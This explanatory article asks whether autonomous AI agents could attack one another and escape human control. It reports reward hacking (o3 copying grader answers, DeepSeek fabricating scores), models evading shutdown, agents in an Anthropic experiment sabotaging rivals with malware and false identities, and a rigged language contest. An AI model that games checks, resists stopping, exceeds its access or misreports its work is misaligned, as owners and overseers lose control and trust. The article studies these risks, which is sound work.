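# Could autonomous AI agents attack one another and escape human control?

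## What is the warning, and what has to be true for it to hold?

An AI agent is an AI model that receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's email, and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. People use agents to write software, book flights and manage calendars. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and heads of AI companies warned that when large numbers of agents meet, they could hack one another on their own, that each attack could provoke a more severe one, and that people could become unable to follow or stop the exchange.

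Suppose two companies share an online system for tracking deliveries. One company's agent keeps the records complete, and the other's deletes old entries. The record-keeping agent detects that entries are disappearing, classifies this as a break-in and locks the account that is deleting them. The clean-up agent can no longer do its job, classifies the lockout as an attack, and uses a flaw in the system to get back in and disable the record-keeping agent's account. No outsider broke in, and nobody told either agent to attack. The exchange takes four minutes and fills several thousand lines of log, which the two owners will read the next morning.

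The fear of machines escaping human control is much older than this. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026) recounts two early predictions by mathematicians. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people could not stop them. The article sorts today's doomsday scenarios into two general categories: a self-improving superintelligence that ends up controlling people, and a rogue state or criminal who uses AI as a weapon. The conflict over delivery records fits neither category, because it could arise between any two agents with incompatible tasks, without superintelligence or malicious intent.

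### The basic terms

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw that let it reserve places much further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Later he asked for a higher place on a waitlist. The assistant discovered that any user could cancel somebody else's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man got what he literally asked for, but he presumably did not intend to remove anyone else, and this difference between his request and his intent is misalignment.

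Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it and intervene in time. In the delivery example, the owners can see everything and could understand it with some effort, but they are half a day late to intervene. Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. This is a much stronger condition than "going rogue", which ABC News uses to mean only that an agent has acted beyond its task. The gym assistant went rogue in that sense, but nothing in the story suggests that its owner was unable to switch it off.

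A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, for instance while developers test its hacking skills.

A swarm is a set of many agents running at once that share information or divide work, whether or not anyone designed them to. Swarms can be harmless. *What is an "AI swarm"* (CBS News, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses one to retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains people in cybersecurity, told CBS News that a swarm divides the work, leaves notes for the next agent and changes approach when it is blocked. In the same report, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compared swarms to a colony of bees, all working for the hive. That comparison fits a thousand copies of one model with one task better than agents from rival companies, which have no common goal.

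### Who raised the alarm

Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gave an early and fairly careful statement of the warning in 2025. They wrote that older autonomous software followed a known set of rules, whereas today's agents rely on large language models, whose workings are hard to observe and which can respond differently to the same input. That makes a single agent hard to predict. Their main point, though, is that problems can arise between agents even when each one is aligned. Agents may fail to coordinate, have conflicting goals, or, in a large group, develop behaviour that none of them shows alone.

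The SIPRI researchers' example of conflicting goals has two states, one with an agent that attacks computer networks and one with an agent that defends them. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks gain more access, while the defending agent might learn that striking back protects the network better than staying passive. Each lesson makes the other more useful, and the result is a "conflict spiral" with consequences outside the network. The researchers say this could happen unless people apply proper oversight and rules for managing escalation. As a precedent, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-frequency trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that they estimate cost about $1 trillion. The crash is good evidence that interaction alone can do damage, since none of those programs needed to be misaligned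 or even clever, but it isn't evidence that agents attack one another. In the more ordinary scenario that the researchers call highly likely, criminals or governments hijack the exchanges between agents, for example by tricking one into giving up secrets.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, published in November 2025 on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, illustrates the same worry with a fictional disaster set in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a major internet provider. Agents at many companies automatically start replacement servers at other cloud firms, where defending agents interpret the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow traffic for existing ones. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars stop in the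 road and block ambulances, retail investors' trading agents add to the disruption, and hundreds of people die.

The writer admits that experts could quibble with the details. No agent in the story hacks anything, which is odd for a contribution to a debate on hacking. All the damage comes from agents that misread what other agents are doing while carrying out their own jobs, several of which are defensive. The writer says these agents "inadvertently collude", but they don't cooperate either. Schneier on Security suggests that so few people study such cascades because most reports on the risks of agents come from consultancies and cloud companies that sell protection to single organisations, and no customer pays for protection against a failure of the whole system.

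Krueger's warnings are the most sweeping. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and published two newspaper and magazine articles in March 2026. *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026) starts from Moltbook, an online platform on which AI agents post messages to one another. Krueger argues that agents that seem safe in isolation may behave dangerously among other agents. Testers cannot rule this out, in Krueger's view, because new ideas and trends keep appearing in any social setting and no test can reproduce them all. Krueger adds that people are handing over more and more decisions to AI, and that researchers have documented AI systems disabling shutdown mechanisms and attempting to copy themselves. Together, Krueger argues, these developments could produce AI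 that can "survive and reproduce autonomously". Moltbook itself is weak evidence for this. Krueger acknowledges that people give the agents there their instructions, that some people have impersonated agents, and that a post calling for a "total purge" of humanity was probably somebody's joke.

Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), published three weeks later, is based on three incidents. An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another bulk-deleted the emails of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, and ignored repeated commands to stop. A Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. "Three in three weeks is a pattern," wrote Krueger, though the period was slightly longer, since two of the three already appear in the earlier article. The pattern is of agents overstepping their instructions. In none of the three cases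 did one agent act against another, and Yue was able to shut hers down.

Krueger also argues that developers can't simply program in a rule against such behaviour, because they don't program these systems line by line. In Krueger's account, they grow them through something like trial and error and don't understand the result, and their tests can show that a system is dangerous but never that it is safe. Krueger therefore concludes that governments should shut down advanced AI development worldwide by controlling the chips it depends on. The SIPRI researchers have a similar worry but call for neutral sandboxes where models from different companies can interact, and for norms of behaviour between agents.

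Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, added his own warning in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

### Three versions of the warning

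These people fear different things. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, distinguishes between miscoordination, conflict and collusion. With one addition, his distinction divides most of the warnings into three versions.

In the conflict version, agents fight one another and people suffer the damage. The delivery quarrel and the spiral between two states' agents are both examples. The fictional cascade of 2028 is a borderline case, because the agents fail to coordinate but the effects are those of a fight.

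In the collusion version, agents join forces against outsiders or their own operators, as in Amodei's botnet. Testing agents one at a time gives limited protection against this because, according to Anderson, safety properties often fail to carry over from individuals to groups. One such property is corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. A group of agents can resist correction even if each member would accept it alone. People can also cause this failure deliberately. Anderson cites a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate copies of Anthropic's model Claude, none of which had the whole plan.

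In the arms-race version of the warning, human attackers automate their attacks, human defenders automate their defences in response, and the contest speeds up until nobody can follow it. This does not require misalignment, since every agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

Evidence for one version of the warning can easily count against another. If agents cooperate readily, collusion becomes a greater concern and conflict a lesser one. The remedies can also work against each other. Anderson notes that training agents to work together may make them too willing to follow a group, while training them in competition may teach them to exploit and fight.

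### The argument in six premises

Written out as a chain, the warning comes to this:

1. Agents with incompatible tasks will meet on shared systems. Few people dispute that agents will meet. Anthropic, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), called an increase in real-world contact between agents imminent, and thought that it could outgrow contact among humans before anyone knows how to make it go well. The same month Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, gave the Australian government a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries. How often their tasks will be incompatible is a separate matter, and less clear.

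2. Some of those agents will be able and willing to attack. "Willing" means no more here than that an agent will take a harmful route if the route leads to its goal. The gym assistant met both conditions, on a very small scale.

3. Clashes will escalate instead of settling. An agent that meets an obstacle can also give up, ask a person, or come to terms. When Anthropic put agents with clashing tasks on one machine, some runs ended in sabotage and others in a truce.

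4. Attack will outpace defence, or the contest will push people to hand over decisions. On the first half, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* (2026) repeats an old rule of the security trade, that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that an agent need not be better than a human hacker at everything, since an advantage in speed or scale may be enough. The second half is the subject of Persuasion's *Delegation and Destruction*, whose writer could not at first see why people would fail to hit the "off" switch on a machine running wild. What changed the writer's mind was the thought that people will almost inevitably delegate more and more authority to agents.

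5. People will not notice, or will not stop it in time. Existing institutions, as Anthropic observed, assume that oversight at human speed is enough. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND told CBS News that the capabilities of swarms have already outrun people's ability to monitor them. Lee, in the same report, was confident that people can keep control. Both are experts' judgements, and neither settles the matter.

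6. The agents can keep running after people cut them off, and the harm is large. These are two claims, and the first is the more doubtful. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates breaking into a system and breaking out of one, both of which AI agents have done, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., early 2025), the fullest survey of these dangers, stated that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. Some have emerged since.

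The three versions lean on the premises to different degrees:

| Premise | Conflict | Collusion | Arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents with incompatible tasks meet | Yes | Contact only; the tasks can be compatible | True by design |
| 2. Agents are able and willing to attack | Yes | Yes | Ability only; people supply the will |
| 3. Clashes escalate | Yes | No | No; human rivals keep the contest going |
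| 4. Attack outpaces defence, or people hand over decisions | Yes, either half | Attack must beat the target's defences | Yes, either half |
| 5. People do not notice or stop it in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Agents survive being cut off, and the harm is large | Large harm only | Both, for a lasting takeover | Large harm only |

The "No" under collusion matters most for interpreting the evidence. The collusion version doesn't need a conflict that escalates, so an experiment in which rival agents reliably made peace would seriously weaken the conflict version but not the collusion version. It might even support the collusion version if the agents made peace on terms that harmed their owners. The versions also differ in whether the agents must survive being cut off. Fighting agents can do all their damage in fifteen minutes, as the trading programs did, but a takeover by a botnet would be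 limited if revoking its access stopped it.

A chain of premises like this is weaker than it seems at first. Suppose each of the six premises had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. All six together would then have about a 26 per cent chance, or about 33 per cent without the escalation premise. These numbers are invented, and the condition "given that the earlier ones held" matters because a more capable model makes several of the premises more likely at once. But the three versions are separate routes to harm, so the chance that at least one comes true is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one.

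## Why would an agent with an ordinary task attack another agent?

The gym assistant that removed a stranger from a waitlist had no instruction to harm anyone. The second premise of the warning depends on whether an agent doing ordinary work, for an owner who wants no trouble, would also disable another agent that was in its way. There are two main reasons to think it might. The training that makes agents good at finishing tasks can also reward harmful ways of finishing them, and some computer scientists and philosophers think that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain power and remove obstacles.

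### How training can reward an attack

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of human text, then train it to finish tasks using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As Hindustan Times describes it, the model makes hundreds of attempts at a task whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem or a piece of software that has to pass tests. When an attempt reaches the right answer, training reinforces the whole series of steps that led there, so the model becomes more likely to take similar steps in future. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has heard people call this "pathfinding training".

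The program that scores each attempt checks only the final result, so an attempt that repairs the software and one that makes the tests pass without repairing anything get the same reward. The second is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the reward rises during training while performance on the true objective falls. This is usually hard to measure because nobody has a perfect record of the true objective, so the researchers built tasks for which they had one. When they trained small models against a checker that was too lenient in one respect, true performance suffered in every repetition of the experiment.

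Thaman (2026) gives a typical example in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. An agent had to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them out in two steps. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to build and test a prediction system. It made up plausible test scores and handed in an empty file, describing this in its reasoning as a sensible way to save time.

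According to Toner, two other features of training make this worse. Laboratories use too many tasks for anyone to check each one for loopholes. They also train agents to be persistent, because an agent that gives up on hard tasks is not very useful, but a very persistent agent given an impossible task will look for ways to cheat.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a rival keeps undoing an agent's work, so the agent has a 0.5 probability of finishing its task while the rival is active and a 0.9 probability once it has disabled the rival. If the reward is 1 for finishing and 0 for failing, disabling the rival raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that maximises expected reward will disable the rival unless the expected penalty for doing so exceeds 0.4.

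The expected penalty for an attack is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that somebody catches the agent. If reviewers catch one attack in ten, the penalty has to be more than four times the reward for finishing the task to deter an attack. If the only reviewer is a program that checks the result, the probability of catching the agent is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

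This calculation leaves out several factors. Attacks can fail. If this one works only 60 per cent of the time, and a failed attempt leaves the agent no worse off, it is worth 0.24 instead of 0.4. The value also changes if the rival might strike first. More importantly, the agent usually has other options. If it can ask its owner to settle the matter, and asking gives it a 0.85 probability of finishing its task, the attack is worth only 0.05 more than asking, and even a mild penalty would deter it. But in a training exercise that rewards only the answer, an agent that ends by asking a question scores zero.

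The agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic, because training can lead it to the same behaviour. Suppose that one attempt in ten happens to disable the rival, and that each round of training copies the mix of attempts that succeeded in the round before. Attempts that disable the rival succeed 1.8 times as often as the others (0.9 against 0.5), so their share of all attempts rises from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent after one round, over half after four, and more than 97 per cent after ten. Real training algorithms are less crude than this, but they push behaviour in the same direction.

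If no attempt ever disables the rival, though, the share stays at zero, because this kind of training can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. This is a weakness in the argument, since most training exercises presumably contain no rival to disable. A model can still learn a more general habit of getting around obstacles from them, but only experiments can show whether this habit extends to other agents.

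Penalties can also lead an agent to hide its misbehavior instead of stopping it, because an agent may lower its expected penalty either by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating from a human scorer, although no such scorer existed.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

The second reason for concern is an argument that predates this kind of training. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to another goal, and some instrumental goals would help with almost any other goal. Stephen Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that intelligent agents with very different aims would converge on the same few instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow summarises these as surviving, keeping one's present desires, improving oneself and acquiring resources.

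The argument starts from the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goal. A very capable system could have the goal of curing diseases or of calculating the digits of pi. With either goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and has more computing power, so it has a reason to seek both. Anything that threatens either one is then an obstacle. In the delivery example, the clean-up agent can't delete old entries from a locked account, so access becomes an instrumental goal, even though the agent has no interest in power as such. The record-keeping agent controls that access, which makes it an obstacle.

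In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that an agent naturally acquires the subgoal of understanding and controlling its environment, and that this could endanger other entities. One of his examples is a military system that is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks and might come to treat people as obstacles to that goal.

### The power-seeking theorem

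In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show that the tendency to seek power follows from the structure of many environments, without assuming that agents have human-like drives such as ambition. Their agent moves through a world with a finite number of states, each with some reward. It has complete information about this world and always follows the best possible strategy, called an optimal policy. They define a state's power as, roughly, how well the agent could do from that state, averaged across many different goals.

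In a small example of this result, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it switches off permanently. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in room A or room B. "Off", A and B each have a different reward, and only the long-run average reward counts. There are six ways to distribute the three rewards, and "off" gets the highest in two of them. In the other four, the agent does best by going right. With a thousand rooms instead of two, switching off would be the best choice in one case out of 1,001.

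The same example shows how to measure power. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent gets 1/2 on average when it is off and 2/3 when it can choose freely between two rooms, because it can take the better one.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for one of the rooms produces an assignment that favours staying on. So assignments that favour switching off can never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost kills the player if it goes the wrong way. Even if the points were rearranged almost arbitrarily, staying alive would usually be best, because a dead player can no longer reach any of the thousands of outcomes open to a living one. They conclude that ideal agents of this kind would generally prevent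 people from switching them off, if they physically could.

The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of a trained model. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents see only part of their environment and rarely have optimal strategies. "Most reward functions" also refers to a count of mathematical possibilities, whereas developers deliberately choose rewards and try to choose good ones. Nor does the theorem show that agents would come into conflict. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that nobody yet formally understands whether, or when, seeking power means disempowering other agents.

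Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to bring the theory closer to trained systems. They assume that a model is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, where training doesn't determine the reward, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that models don't generalise like this. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also know not to steal an unattended albino snake, and current models also apply much of what they learned in familiar cases to new ones. This criticism of the assumption seems right, but models can carry over bad habits too, and a habit of going around obstacles might be one of them.

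### Would help, or will happen?

Gallow's main objection to the argument is that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because they would have to give up too much and would usually fail. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. In the worked example above, 0.4 is the value to the agent of the rival's absence, and whether the agent attacks depends on how much is subtracted from that value.

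In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow then uses decision theory to test the stronger claim, imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between any two options, random desires are just as likely to favour either one, so there is no general bias towards survival or resources. Gallow finds three weaker biases, towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards options that leave more choices open later. The last is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But a plan that keeps many choices open is also less predictable, so the first and third biases conflict, and Gallow admits to having no idea which would prevail in a particular decision.

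Other philosophers dispute different steps. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2025) points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne partly sympathize with doubts about how far the argument reaches. They compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

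Gallow assumes that an agent can care about how it gets somewhere as well as where it ends up, and this is the part of the case that bears most directly on today's agents. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might also prefer not to interrupt its calculations to fight anybody. In the simple fork above, only where the agent ends up matters. Training that checks only the result resembles the fork, because it gives a model no reason to care about the route. The model may still have learned to care from human text or from other stages of its training, and developers do try to teach it to. So the objection is persuasive about agents with random desires, but less so about agents trained only for results. How far a given model's training focused on results is an empirical question.

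### Why an agent may resist being stopped

The same incentive that leads an agent to attack a rival can lead it to act against its owner. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off halfway, so if finishing is all that counts, it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own existence. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the problem to persistence. An agent has to overcome setbacks to be useful, and it starts to resist when it treats an order to stop as another setback.

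Corrigibility originally meant somewhat more than being willing to accept correction or shutdown. In the 2015 definition, which Thorstad quotes, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it keeps itself correctable as it changes.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under some fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the agent cares only about consequences, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent could prefer to continue but also prefer to stop if somebody asks, like a dog that would rather eat something disgusting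 it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to.

As a remedy, the computer scientist Stuart Russell favours making the agent uncertain about what people really want, so that it treats a request to stop as information. Suppose an agent gives a 95 per cent chance that finishing its task is worth 1 to its owner and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to a disaster worth −10. The expected value of finishing is 0.45, so the agent carries on. The owner then tells it to stop. The agent takes this as evidence that something is wrong and raises the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Finishing now has an expected value of −1.2 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent stops. The remedy works only if the agent's goal is to do what the owner wants. An agent whose goal is to pass a test does not count the disaster as a loss, so the owner's request does not lower the value it places on finishing.

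Another proposal is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad objects that this makes them perform worse. In a simple game in which agents collect coins and can press a button for extra time, a neutral agent often doesn't take the extra time, so it collects fewer coins. Oren Perez, a law professor, concludes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that engineers have made real progress on agents' resistance to being stopped but have no robust solution. *The Law of Stop* is mostly about the legal side of stopping AI systems.

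Even a complete solution to corrigibility would not by itself prevent agents from attacking one another, because corrigibility only concerns how an agent responds to the people in charge of it. An agent that would stop as soon as its owner asked could still attack a rival agent before it was told to stop.

### What current models do

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks that could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and first stage of training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of only 0.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the two models' later training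 also differed in other ways.

When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding shortcuts, the rate also rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found something similar in newer models. Gui gave nine models 20 real programming problems in a sealed environment, with all traces of the solutions removed. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, usually after getting stuck on an honest attempt, and some searched well outside the project they were working on. Gui chose problems hard enough to provoke this, so the result shows what models do when they are stuck but is weak evidence of how often they cheat in everyday work. Gui regards the behaviour as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers, rather than a sign of intelligence.

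*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) measured the problem by comparing agents' scores on visible and hidden tests for 30 large programming tasks. The leading agents all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of that gap could come from honest attempts that produced fragile code, so it is a less precise measure than Thaman's logs of what each agent did.

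Developers can reduce reward hacking. In Thaman's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated 3.9 per cent of the time, while the later Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions. Protecting the tasks better helped even more. When Thaman restricted access to the grading files and checked each step, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

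The best-known experiment on shutdown, which Thorstad discusses in detail, is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would switch the model off. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to allow it cut this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down removed the resistance. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain a large part of the original result.

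In the largest test so far, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of half-finished work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models had clear instructions and could verify whether a request came from their authorised operator. On average, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers.

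Before they added the verification step, Biyani and colleagues had run a smaller version without it. They had also hidden fake requests to stop in files that the agents read while working, where the right response was to ignore them. The results on the command-line tasks differ sharply between models:

| Model | Did not stop, with verification | Did not stop, without verification | Stopped for a fake request (out of 32) |
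|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The last column matters for clashes between agents because a rival can disable an agent that stops for anyone who asks. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but without a way to verify them, it also ignored almost a quarter of the real ones. Giving agents a way to check who is speaking removes much of this trade-off, which is one of the more practical findings in this area.

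The agents gave mostly mundane reasons. In 39 per cent of the refusals on the command-line tasks, the agent called the request suspicious, and in 22 per cent it put the task first. After a budget warning that came with an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Some agents verified that the request was genuine and carried on anyway.

Low rates in this test are encouraging, but the test covers only part of the problem. The agents had no opportunity to prevent a request from arriving, and they were pursuing goals that people had just given them, not goals they might have picked up in training. Together, these studies support the claim that some models take unintended routes when the intended one is hard, and that a few keep working after an order to stop. None of them put a second agent in the way, so experiments that do are needed to find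 out whether a model would disable a rival.

### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hides the important issues. On this view, software pursues the objective people gave it rather than rebelling, and if the outcome is bad, people chose the objective badly. Hindustan Times similarly says that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing what their training had rewarded.

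But "the objective people gave it" could mean the words of the request, the intent behind it, or what training rewarded. The gym assistant followed the words of its owner's request and ignored his probable intent. Gui's models had the task of fixing a fault, and they looked for somebody else's fix. That would have earned the kind of reward they received in training, but it is a strange way to follow the words of the task. So agents often don't do what their users told them to do, and it is more plausible that they do what their training reinforced.

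The objection doesn't refute the alarm, because the alarm doesn't depend on agents rebelling. Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, which doesn't require malice. The worked example doesn't involve malice either, since the agent disables a rival purely to raise its chance of finishing. Saying "It was only pursuing its objective" more or less restates the second premise. Techdirt doesn't treat its complaint about the word as a reason for calm, and the same article finds it worrying that agents have impersonated people online.

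If the objection is right that harmful routes come from careless rewards, developers are responsible for those routes and can do something about them, as Thaman's better-protected tasks show. It also gives us less reason to read the recent incidents as evidence that agents have lasting aims of their own. That matters more for the sixth premise, that agents keep running after people cut them off, than for the second. An agent whose only goal is to finish a clean-up job tonight has no obvious reason to hide a copy of itself for next week, but it may still have a reason to disable an agent that is blocking the job.

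## Have AI agents attacked one another?

AI agents have attacked one another, but nearly all the evidence comes from experiments. In the most important one, the experimenters gave the agents tasks that could not all succeed. That experiment is still the most direct test of the second premise, because each agent had a rival in its way and could choose how to respond.

### Three agents and one program

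Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. A fourth machine held the back end of an application, the part that runs on a server out of users' sight. The back end was written in Python, and each agent had to rewrite it in a different language (Go, Rust or TypeScript). The agents started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model and observed each run for four hours.

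When an agent deployed its own version, it replaced another agent's. All the models quickly took this for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the others. Agents disabled their rivals' accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rivals' programs. They also planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work, and some gave their own programs a false identity so that rivals would leave them alone. Anthropic describes the malware as self-replicating and increasingly aggressive.

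The agents' written reasoning suggests that at least some of them recognized the harm. A copy of Claude Mythos Preview considered taking away the others' access and called the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. This fits what Anthropic had already found in a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) that it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Measurements of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line as it did so. The finding is about destructive actions in general rather than fights between agents, but it makes it harder to attribute all the sabotage to agents not noticing what they were doing.

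Whether the agents "hacked" each other depends partly on how the word is defined. The malware is close to what most people mean by it, but the lockouts are not, because the agents had administrator rights on the shared machine and could disable an account without breaking into anything. So for the second premise, the experiment is better evidence that agents are willing than that they are able. The evidence that agents can get into systems where they have no rights comes from other incidents, such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

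### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent shut the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. A run counted as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution. The rest were still unresolved when the four hours ended.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs (117 or 118 of 120) ended in a truce, which puts the underlying rate for this set-up between about 93 and 99 per cent. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never settled, and each left dozens of fights unresolved. Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Chance can't explain the gap between these models and the oldest two.

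The 98 per cent describes only how Mythos 5's runs ended. Mythos 5 also sabotaged its rivals, and Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often succeeded in locking the other agents out before making peace. In some runs they then reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that skill at settling conflicts doesn't simply come with other capabilities, and that a more capable model can take forceful action faster. The second premise depends on how runs began, and every model did badly at that stage. The endings bear on the third premise, that clashes escalate, and the newer models did far better there. An owner might care about both, since a conflict that the agents later settle can still take a service down for an hour.

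A truce isn't always what the owners would have wanted, either. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the application perform best, and agreed that the winner would keep the code. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the others conceded. The tasks were incompatible, so two of the three agents had to fail anyway. But in a real company, the people who had asked for Go and TypeScript would discover that their agents had agreed to set aside their instructions after losing a contest that the Rust agent had skewed in its own favour.

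In many of the truces, the agents also removed their malicious code, left written apologies in the shared files and asked for a person to step in. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs omits this in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), and says that the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators afterwards. Anthropic's description contains no such finding, and these agents were at least not hiding everything. Krell more plausibly contrasts the agents with human developers, who would message a colleague before doing anything drastic.

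### A fight that the experimenters arranged

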